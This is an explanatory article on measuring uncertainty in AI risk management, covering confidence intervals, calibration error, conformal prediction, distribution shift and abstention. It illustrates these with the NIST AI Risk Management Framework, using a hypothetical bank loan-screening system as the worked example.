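# Uncertainty Measurement in AI Risk Management, from Development to Deployment Monitoring

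## Lifecycle stages and three kinds of uncertainty

AI risk management means identifying how an AI system could cause harm, judging how likely and how serious that harm would be, and reducing it. Governments and standards bodies have written frameworks for this work, many of which follow the lifecycle of a system: planning, data collection, building, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. Uncertainty quantification is a set of methods from statistics and machine learning for expressing, as a number or a range, how far an estimate or output may be wrong. It is relevant to risk management whenever someone has to use a measurement to decide whether a system moves to the next stage. That person needs to know how far to trust the measurement, and should decide beforehand how its uncertainty will affect the decision.

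### Risk, and why the assessment repeats

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A transcription tool that gets one word in fifty wrong poses little risk in a podcast archive but a good deal in a hospital pharmacy. An organisation's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it is ready to bear to reach its aims, and residual risk is what remains after it has taken steps to reduce the risk. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It also warns that being unable to measure a risk properly does not mean that the risk is high or that it is low.

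A one-off certificate is not enough because AI systems and their surroundings change. NIST notes that some risks lie dormant and grow as a system adapts, so an early measurement can differ from a later one. It also notes that laboratory results can differ from what happens in real use, and that the company deploying a model may use it in ways that carry risks its developer never saw.

In its non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls for systematic, ongoing risk management in every phase of the AI lifecycle. The phases need not run in order. Under the Australian government's standard, *AI system lifecycle*, a team that finds a problem at any point may have to return to the requirements, data, model or test cases.

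*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, credits the main frameworks with treating risk management as ongoing work, but points out that they are instructions for organisations and contain no method for computing risk from a system's observed behaviour. MIT's *AI lifecycle stages* used a language model to sort a large collection of governance documents by stage, and found that they mention risks most often at deployment and monitoring rather than at data collection. That is late, since a gap in the data is usually easier to fill before anyone has built a model on it.

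### Output, test result and risk estimate

People who call an AI system "uncertain" may mean different things. Output uncertainty is how likely a single prediction or answer is to be wrong. Test-result uncertainty is how far a performance measurement, such as accuracy, may be from the true value. Risk-estimate uncertainty is how unsure an assessor is about the likelihood or severity of a harm.

Suppose developers test a hypothetical tumour-detection system on 100,000 old chest scans and it gets 95,000 right. Its true accuracy on similar scans is very probably between 94.9% and 95.1%, so the test-result uncertainty is tiny. The system then gives a 55% chance of a tumour on a blurred scan. Output uncertainty for that scan is about as large as it can be for a yes-or-no question, and a bigger test would not reduce it. The hospital also wants to know how many people the system's mistakes will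 harm each year. That depends on how often a radiologist catches the mistakes and how a late diagnosis affects a patient, and an honest assessor might estimate anywhere from two to forty.

A system can also be confident about each scan while its overall accuracy remains uncertain. If the makers had tested only 20 scans and the system had got 19 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. Similarly, a hospital with ten years of follow-up records may know its yearly harm rate fairly well, while individual scans remain just as uncertain.

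The uncertainty that matters most changes from stage to stage. The OECD names the phases and asks for traceable records of datasets, processes and decisions, but leaves open what to measure. Filled in with ordinary practice, the stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | Decision | Uncertainty that bears on it | Record to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Whether to build, for what use, at what risk tolerance | Risk estimate, mostly from judgement and similar systems | Intended use, tolerance, first risk assessment |
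| Data collection | Whether the data resemble the people and conditions of use | Gaps in the sample, errors in the labels | Sources, dates, exclusions, known gaps |
| Building | Which model to keep, whether to correct its confidence scores | Output uncertainty on data held back from training | Model version, settings, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Testing | Release, restrict or send back | Test-result uncertainty, overall and by group | Test set, sample size, intervals, failures |
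| Deployment | Where to use it, and when a person takes over | Output uncertainty at the new site, which may differ from the test | Conditions of use, handover rule, residual risk |
| Operation and monitoring | Continue, retrain, restrict or stop | Whether a worse month is chance or a real change | Outputs, outcomes, incidents, revised risk estimate |
| Retirement | When to withdraw, and what takes over | Risk estimate for stopping against carrying on | Reason, date, data kept, users affected |

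Organizations divide the lifecycle differently. In *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, puts a separate phase of real-world performance evaluation after monitoring. NIST's *Audience* (2023) adapts the OECD's scheme so that testing runs through the whole lifecycle, and recommends that different people build and verify a model.

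### Noise in the world and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty about an outcome can come from randomness in the world, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, or from a lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds on both questions, but a dictionary can resolve only the one about the word.

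For a project team, this is largely a question of where to spend money. If a model does badly on young patients because it has seen few of them, more records of young patients should help. If patients with identical records have different outcomes, more records of the same kind won't help, but a new blood test might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a measurement can separate cases that looked inseparable, so what counts as irreducible uncertainty depends on what the team is prepared to change.

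The textbook distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unreliable. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of hypotheses left. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to tell apart in practice. In experiments the paper cites, the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.8 to 0.999, so using both gave little more information than using one.

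*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds a mathematical counterexample in which no amount of data from the system's normal use removes the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind does. The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is even less clear for chatbots, because a vague question looks like noise until the chatbot asks the user what they meant. A risk assessment that splits its uncertainty neatly into two percentages therefore deserves some suspicion. It is more useful to name the observation that would reduce the uncertainty and say whether anyone can get it.

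### Confidence intervals

Test-result uncertainty exists because a test is a sample. A system that gets 950 of 1,000 cases right has a measured accuracy of 95%, but another 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range that comes from a method which captures the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. For right-or-wrong data, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With measured accuracy $\hat p$, $n$ cases and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

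$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

When a model gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 93.5% to 96.2%. If release requires 94% accuracy, this test doesn't establish that the model meets the requirement, even though its measured accuracy is 95%.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives almost the same answer here but goes wrong on small tests. For 19 right out of 20, its upper end is about 105%. For 20 out of 20, its interval has zero width, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with a known true accuracy and found that, with 100 cases, the familiar "95%" interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Still, a poor interval is better than none, which is what most readers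 get. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 papers presenting AI benchmarks, of which 16% reported any statistics.

A system that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If it fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. A service with a million requests a day could therefore fail 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. For $n$ trials without a failure, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such trials. Few organisations can run enough trials to establish whether the rate of a rare and very serious harm is low enough.

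These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the system's actual use. A thousand scans from fifty patients carry less information than a thousand scans from a thousand patients. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, so if the test cases don't represent actual use, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the interval is narrow.

### Calibration error

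Output uncertainty usually reaches the user as a probability, and the obvious check is whether such probabilities come true. A system is calibrated when the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised a one-number summary, the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

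$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. With 1,000 invented answers in three bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
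| 60% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065, which means that stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests this measure for risk-averse uses, where an average might hide one dangerously miscalibrated bin.

The measure has weaknesses that matter to anyone who writes it into a release rule. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the result depends on the number of bins. Put all 1,000 answers above into one bin and the average confidence is 83.5% against an accuracy of 79%, so the error drops to 0.045 without any change to the system. (The 60% bin is underconfident, and it cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere.)

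A worse problem is that a system that attached "79%" to every answer would score a perfect zero without helping users tell good answers from bad. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes this. Lower is better, and the system in the table scores about 0.158, compared with 0.166 for the one that always gives 79%.

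### Conformal prediction

Calibration error describes how a system did. Split conformal prediction offers a guarantee in advance, at the price of sometimes giving several answers instead of one. Its output is a set of possible answers, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true one. The method wraps around any finished model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, which for a target of 95% goes like this:

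1. **Score.** Take 500 labelled cases that the model never saw in training. Give each a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer. A high score marks a bad miss.
2. **Quantile.** Sort the scores from low to high. With $n$ cases and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, pick the score at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here 501 × 0.95 is 475.95, so the rank is 476. Suppose the score at that rank is 0.80.
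3. **Prediction set.** For a new case, include every answer that would score 0.80 or less, meaning every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

Suppose a patient has disease A, B, C or D. A model gives B a probability of 60%, D 25%, A 10% and C 5%, and the conformal prediction set is {B, D}. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) uses a set like this to show why it would appeal to a doctor, who can order the test that tells B from D.

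The guarantee, leaving aside tied scores, is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which here means between 95% and 95.2%. It holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces large and useless sets. The proof rests on a simple idea. If the new case comes from the same source as the 500 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 501, so it lands at rank 476 or lower at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call the condition exchangeability: shuffling the old and new cases together would make no difference to the probabilities.

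The 95% coverage is an average over cases and is not guaranteed for any individual patient. In an illustration from Bellotti and Zhao, a predictor with a 90% target covers 89.5% of patients overall, but 94% of men and 85% of women. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the extreme version, where a predictor reaches 90% by covering all the familiar kinds of case and failing systematically on the unfamiliar ones. A team can even out coverage by calibrating separately for each group it cares about, but this leaves fewer calibration cases per group, tends to enlarge the prediction sets, and protects only the groups the team specified.

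### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a credit model built on older, mostly male cardholders and then applied to younger applicants. Shift can also happen over time, as when hospitals replace their scanners. A system is robust if it maintains its performance through such changes, but any shift that alters the scores breaks exchangeability and therefore the conformal guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) proves that the guarantee can fail even when the people served stay the same, if the language model runs under a different configuration from the one used for calibration.

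*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how much a model's performance can drop on patients from a different place. Eniolade trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. On held-back patients from the same hospital, all five had an AUROC of 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Their calibration error after correction was at most 0.022. On 97 patients from Boston, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and calibration error rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. Conformal sets meant to contain the true diagnosis in 90% of cases did so in 21% to 25%. A model that called nearly everyone ill would get about the same coverage, since 23.7% of the Boston patients had the disease.

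The test was deliberately harsh. The disease was far more common in the Indian data, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical Indian values. The 21% figure should therefore not be taken as normal. But the internal results showed no sign of the problem, and a team that stopped at internal testing would have documented excellent results.

The damage from a distribution shift is also hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, calibrating on data from its first months and testing on data from after July 2020. Although all eight tasks went through the same disruption, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one and 77 on another. Standard shift detectors detected a shift on every task, but the strength of the signal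 was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (a correlation of 0.19 at most).

Lee found a better predictor in how heavily a model relied on its most important input (correlation 0.83). But this result comes from eight tasks and one family of models, and the relation was much weaker for neural networks. So an operator who gets a shift alarm still has to compare predictions with outcomes to learn whether anything has gone wrong. Bellotti and Zhao suggest using coverage as the warning sign, which works where the true answers arrive quickly, but in credit scoring or patient survival they may take years.

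### Abstention

A system can hand doubtful cases to a person instead of answering them. Researchers call this abstention, or classification with a reject option, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the idea to papers from 1970. The 1,000 answers in the calibration table show the trade-off. If the system answers everything, 21% of its answers are wrong. If it hands over the 200 cases in the 60% bin, the error rate on the rest falls to 17.5%. If it keeps only the 95% bin, the error rate falls to 10%, but people have to handle 500 cases. The right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is relative to the specialist time that review takes. It also depends on whether the specialist does any better on the hard cases, which is worth checking.

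Abstention only works if low confidence goes with wrong answers, and this link is uneven in language models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and were underconfident on easy ones. Under a handover rule based on confidence, a system with this pattern would keep hard cases it should pass on and pass on easy ones it would have got right.

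Even on open research problems, a frontier model's stated confidence can carry some usable signal. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state its odds on each, and then attempt 87 of them. The odds had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that when a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher odds about 71% of the time. That is good enough for choosing which conjectures to try first, but rather weak grounds for skipping a check.

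Another possible rule uses conformal sets: the system answers when the set contains exactly one label and refers the case otherwise. Under distribution shift, this rule can fail without any outward sign. One of Eniolade's five models, a logistic regression, produced a single-label set for all 97 Boston patients. The rule would have referred none of them to a doctor, even though about three-quarters of the labels were wrong.

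## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to write a guide to managing the risks of AI. NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops, and published a concept paper and two drafts for comment. It released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023.

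The framework is voluntary, and organisations can adopt all or part of it. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size, in any sector, using any kind of AI. This breadth explains much of its treatment of uncertainty. NIST repeatedly asks organisations to measure and document things, but almost never says how precise they should be.

### Stages and functions

NIST divides the work on an AI system into design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. Design includes planning and data collection, and development covers building the system. Neither testing nor retirement has its own stage, though an organisation should have a procedure for phasing systems out safely.

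Four functions apply across these stages. Govern sets policy and responsibilities for the whole organisation. Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and tracking risks, and Manage covers deciding how to respond to them. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" (MAP 1.5). Most users would begin with Govern and then move to Map, but NIST expects them to move back and forth between functions.

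A companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. It is voluntary too, and NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps".

### A loan screener under Govern and Map

Suppose a regional bank wants an AI system to screen applications for personal loans. The system would estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, approve the safest applications, refuse the riskiest and pass the rest to a loan officer. NIST mostly leaves it to organisations to decide what form their records take, so the document names in this table are ordinary ones:

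| Function | Work on the loan screener | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assign responsibility, schedule reviews, plan for withdrawal | AI risk policy, entry in the bank's inventory of AI systems |
| Map | Define the use, its limits and the possible harms; decide whether to build | Context statement, risk register |
| Measure | Test before release, then track in use | Test report, list of unmeasured risks, monitoring reports |
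| Manage | Release, restrict or stop; respond to incidents | Release decision, risk response plan, residual-risk statement, incident log |

Under Govern, the bank's executives take responsibility for decisions about the screener's risks, and its lawyers work out which laws apply. Those laws can limit what the engineers do later. In the Playbook, NIST warns that some techniques for reducing bias rely on demographic information and could conflict with the ban on intentional discrimination.

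Map starts with the context statement, in which the bank specifies that the screener is for salaried applicants who want to borrow up to $20,000. The bank also sets a risk tolerance: at most 4% of the loans the screener approves may default within a year. In *Map*, the Playbook chapter on this function, NIST suggests setting a maximum tolerance above which an organisation won't deploy a system, or will retire it early. If mapping the risks proves "prohibitively difficult", the organisation may consider not going ahead. This is one of the few places where NIST treats uncertainty alone as a possible reason to stop.

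Under MAP 2.2, organizations should document the system's knowledge limits, the conditions beyond which it is not known to work. The bank has few records of self-employed borrowers, so it records that they are outside the limits and that their applications go to a loan officer. According to the Playbook, designers should define the limits, and testers should then confirm and refine them. The bank's testers might find, for instance, that the screener also does badly on applicants in their first job.

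The bank wants to know who is able to repay a loan, but its records show only who repaid. The Playbook lists "lendability", along with "hireability" and "criminality", as concepts that can't be observed directly, and suggests documenting how the team turned them into something measurable. A borrower who defaulted because the local factory burned down looks the same in the records as one who could never have afforded the loan. More records would narrow the confidence interval around the default rate, but they wouldn't make default a better measure of ability to repay.

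MAP 5.1 at least comes close to addressing uncertainty in risk estimates. Under it, the bank should document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, drawing on similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The Playbook allows anything from simulations to a red-amber-green scale. A colour is easy for a board to read, but it doesn't show how much the assessor knows. The bank's assessor might mark wrongful refusals amber after estimating 180 to 220 a year, or after estimating 20 to 2,000. The wider estimate probably calls for more investigation, but the board can't tell that from the colour, and MAP 5.1 doesn't specify that the bank should report a range.

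### Validity, reliability, accuracy and robustness

Before testing the screener, the bank has to decide what counts as a good result. NIST takes its main terms from international standards:

- **Validation** is confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use.
- **Reliability** is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.
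- **Accuracy** is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true.
- **Robustness** is a system's ability to keep its level of performance under a variety of circumstances.

A screener could predict defaults accurately in a March test and stop working in November, when a credit bureau changes its data format. It would be accurate on the test but not reliable over the year. It could also be accurate and reliable for salaried applicants but not valid for the self-employed, because validity always refers to a particular use.

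NIST says that accuracy figures should be reported with a description of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. It also notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For example, a screener that relies heavily on which employers are hiring this year may be more accurate now but fail sooner when the economy changes.

NIST extends the standard definition of robustness: a robust system should also behave in ways that minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. This addition makes sense because developers can't test a system in circumstances they haven't thought of, and its performance is likely to drop there. They have more control over what the system does when its performance drops than over whether it drops.

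Two loan-screening systems can lose the same amount of accuracy during a recession but differ in robustness, as NIST uses the term. If one keeps refusing people automatically, while the other detects that the applications no longer resemble its training data and passes them to loan officers, the second is more robust. The bank therefore can't measure robustness by the drop in accuracy alone and has to look at what happened to the applicants as well.

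### Measuring the screener before release

In its introduction to the Measure function, NIST writes that testing should include rigorous performance assessment "with associated measures of uncertainty". This is the framework's clearest statement on uncertainty in test results, but the word "uncertainty" doesn't appear in any of the 72 subcategories. A compliance team that works line by line through the subcategory tables could therefore miss it.

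Suppose the bank runs its finished screener on old applications. Of the loans the screener would have approved, 2,000 have a known outcome, and 70 of those borrowers defaulted within a year. The measured default rate is 3.5%, below the bank's 4% limit. But the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2.8% to 4.4%, so the true rate could well be above the limit.

NIST doesn't say whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval has to meet the tolerance, so two banks could make opposite decisions about releasing this screener and both be following the framework. A bank that wanted the upper end below 4% would need about 6,000 loans with the same measured rate. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, has the same gap. In it, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" but doesn't say how sure they have to be.

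The Playbook's *Measure* chapter goes a little further, listing confidence intervals, standard errors, bootstrapping and cross-validation among the standard approaches for documenting how much a system's results vary. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, here about 0.4 percentage points. Bootstrapping estimates the same thing by repeatedly drawing new samples of 2,000 loans from the original 2,000, with some loans appearing more than once and others not at all. Cross-validation instead trains the model several times on different parts of the data to show how much the result depends on the records used for training. The Playbook doesn't match these methods to decisions or suggest a confidence level, although NIST has since covered the statistics of AI testing in two other documents, AI 800-2 and AI 800-3.

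All of these methods assume that the test data resemble the conditions of use. Under MEASURE 2.3, organisations should therefore demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment, and under MEASURE 2.5 they should document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. If the bank's 2,000 loans all date from years of low unemployment, the test report should state this next to the 3.5%. Eniolade's kidney-disease models show how much results can depend on the match between test data and conditions of use. The Playbook also raises the question of how much distribution shift is acceptable, but leaves organisations to decide.

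#### Risks nobody can measure

Some of the screener's mistakes will never show up in a test. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank doesn't find out, because there is no loan to repay. The old records also lack repayment outcomes for the people loan officers refused. NIST acknowledges in an appendix that for AI systems the true answer may not exist or be available.

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook suggests giving reasons. This may be the framework's most useful provision on uncertainty, because people can easily mistake an empty row in a risk register for a low risk. Under MEASURE 3.2, organisations consider other ways of tracking such risks. The Playbook's suggestions include a way for people to challenge faulty outputs, rewards for outsiders who find problems, and research with affected communities.

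An appeals process would give the bank some idea of how many refusals were wrong, but only among people who appeal. A better method, which NIST doesn't mention, is to lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the screener would have refused. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but it would get an estimate with a proper confidence interval. Organizations sometimes say they cannot measure a risk when they have not paid to measure it, so the documented reason should make clear which is the case.

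#### Safe failure

MEASURE 2.6 also calls for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits. The Playbook suggests testing the system under stress, including beyond its known limits, and recreating the conditions of past incidents. It also suggests chaos engineering, in which engineers break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The organisation then documents the range of conditions under which it has shown that the system fails safely.

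The bank could test the screener on applications from self-employed people, applications with missing fields and applications with incomes in the wrong currency. The screener should refer all of these to a loan officer, so the bank would count how many it referred and how many it decided itself. Even if it referred all 300 applications in such a test, the true rate at which it fails to refer them could still be about 1% (three divided by 300). The test also covers only the kinds of unusual application that the testers thought of.

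The bank also has to decide who the failure should be safe for. The NIST framework doesn't settle this, and a test can't. Automatic refusal protects the bank's money but harms applicants who would have repaid. Sending every application to loan officers avoids that harm, but in a recession it could leave thousands of people waiting for weeks.

### Managing release and operation

In the Manage function, the bank first decides whether to go ahead. It can then reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. It might reduce default risk by having the screener approve fewer people, or transfer part of that risk to an insurer. It might avoid the risk of wrongful automatic refusals by sending every proposed refusal to a loan officer.

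In MANAGE 1.4, NIST asks the organisation to document residual risks to the system's users and buyers. The Playbook chapter *Manage* suggests marking which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or done little to reduce, and setting up a procedure for disclosing them. If the bank sells its screener to a credit union, the credit union should get this list along with the system's known limitations.

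NIST defines these residual risks as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which is hard to take literally because nobody can add an amber rating, a 3.5% default rate and an unknown number of wrongful refusals. A more useful residual-risk statement would list each risk separately with its uncertainty. It would say that the default rate is between 2.8% and 4.4% on loans like those tested, that wrongful refusals are unmeasured, and that self-employed applicants are outside the limits. NIST doesn't ask for the ranges, and without them the credit union would see only the 3.5% default rate.

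The Playbook recommends that organisations work out how to allocate resources to systems "with high uncertainty or where risk management is insufficient", as well as to those they consider high-risk. A system could therefore deserve more attention because little is known about it, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the screener's behaviour once it is in use. The Playbook suggests comparing results before and after release, testing statistically whether the inputs or outputs have shifted, and setting control limits that results would rarely cross by chance. Suppose the bank approves 500 loans a month. At a default rate of 3.5%, it should expect 17 or 18 defaults from each month's loans. A common control limit, three standard deviations above the average, would be about 30. If the true default rate rose to 5%, well above the bank's tolerance, fewer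 than one in five monthly batches of loans would reach that limit.

A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and the bank has to choose the limit without guidance from the framework. Defaults also take up to a year to appear, so the bank will want to watch the applications for earlier signs of change. Those signs can mislead, as Lee found with supply-chain predictions. NIST has since published a separate report, AI 800-4, on monitoring after deployment.

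If monitoring shows that the screener is no longer performing as intended, MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to override it or switch it off, and for clearly assigned responsibility for doing so. The bank would be wise to write down in advance which result triggers that step. Otherwise, the people who depend on the screener will argue about whether a month of poor results was due to chance.

### Generative AI and confident false answers

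In 2023 NIST listed the risks of generative AI among the problems that earlier risk guidance could not deal with. It published more specific guidance, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. A profile applies the framework to a particular sector, technology or use. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the Generative AI Profile helps organisations identify risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them.

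One of these risks is confabulation, NIST's term for what most people call hallucination. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as generating false content and presenting it confidently. Users may believe the content and act on it.

In measurement terms, confabulation is a problem of output uncertainty that the user can't see. The bank can check the calibration of the loan screener's probabilities, but a chatbot produces sentences. If the bank's chatbot tells a self-employed applicant that one year of accounts is enough when the bank requires two, the wrong answer reads just like a right one. Having the chatbot state its confidence might help, but Michael and colleagues found that language models were most overconfident on difficult tests, where users most need the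 warning.

The bank therefore has to measure both how often the chatbot is wrong and how often people act on a wrong answer. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers a month, 2% are wrong, and customers act on half of the wrong ones without checking. Then 100 customers a month act on a wrong answer. If the bank halves the error rate, but customers come to trust the chatbot so much that they act on every wrong answer, the number is still 100. A benchmark score only measures the error rate, so the bank has to study its customers to find out how often they act on wrong answers.

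A more radical remedy in the Playbook is to make the system do less. Its Map chapter contrasts open-ended chatbots, whose risks are difficult to map and measure, with a chatbot that gives templated answers along a set path. The bank's chatbot could hardly invent a lending rule if staff had written all its answers, although it could still choose the wrong answer. NIST also warns that pre-trained models can increase statistical uncertainty, partly because their makers often don't disclose where the training data came from. A bank that buys such a model may be unable to tell whether its test questions were in the training data. If they were, a good score would be weaker evidence that the model can answer new questions.

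For some risks in the profile, no one can estimate even a rough error rate. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary describes NIST's concern that language models could help people without scientific training to analyse information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Past incidents are little help in estimating how likely that is. This uncertainty is about the risk estimate itself, and a larger test set for the model wouldn't remove it.

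### Whether the framework is only descriptive

Critics often say that the framework describes good risk management but not how to do it. NIST prescribes no test method, passing score or risk tolerance. While NIST was still drafting the framework, Kaminski and Haugh asked in *AI RMF 2nd Draft Comments* for a statement in the Playbook about the metrics, measurements and tests needed to support policies. *CENTRY* makes a similar complaint about the main frameworks.

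NIST intended the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", so it deliberately left the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. It probably had to, because the framework covers every sector. A 4% limit on loan defaults is irrelevant to a tumour detector, and even two sensible banks might disagree about it. Where a sector's regulators set their own limits, NIST tells organisations to follow them.

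The framework can also be read as more than descriptive, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, treats it as a source of instructions for companies. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* highlights two instructions in the Map function, which are to choose a solution without AI where that would be more trustworthy and to stop or withdraw a system that exceeds the organisation's maximum risk tolerance. It also identifies a call in the Measure function for regular testing of qualities including validity, reliability and safety.

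Following these instructions would change how a company behaves, but the company sets its own tolerance. A bank that accepted a default rate of 15% would not have to withdraw its screener for reaching that rate, and it could document the whole process properly. NIST sets one limit itself. It says that where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks. It doesn't quantify "severe" or "catastrophic", so this limit also depends on the organisation's judgement.

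The defence works for thresholds and tolerances, but less well for reporting uncertainty. A hospital and a bank need different limits, but both can state how many cases they tested and give an interval around the result. Both can also decide before testing whether the measured figure or the worse end of the interval has to meet the limit. NIST could have asked for this in a subcategory and still let the bank choose the 4% and the 95%. Instead, it asks separately for a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with risk tolerance, and never connects them.

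NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people haven't worked out how to set a risk tolerance. In 2023, it also left for later the question of how to tell whether its framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

Profiles are the obvious place for more specific requirements, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of possible profiles. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. Power grid operators have far more in common with one another than with a bank, so they could more easily agree on how long an AI system may be down or how often it may raise a false alarm.

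### The revision of the framework

NIST always intended to update the framework and planned a formal review by 2028. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise it sooner, by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future work in slides from March 27, 2026. In August, its website still carried a notice above the *Executive Summary* that a revised version was in progress. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the revision. Some websites report a "2.0 draft", but these NIST pages mention no such draft and give no number for the new version. NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision, so the next version could instead be 1.1.

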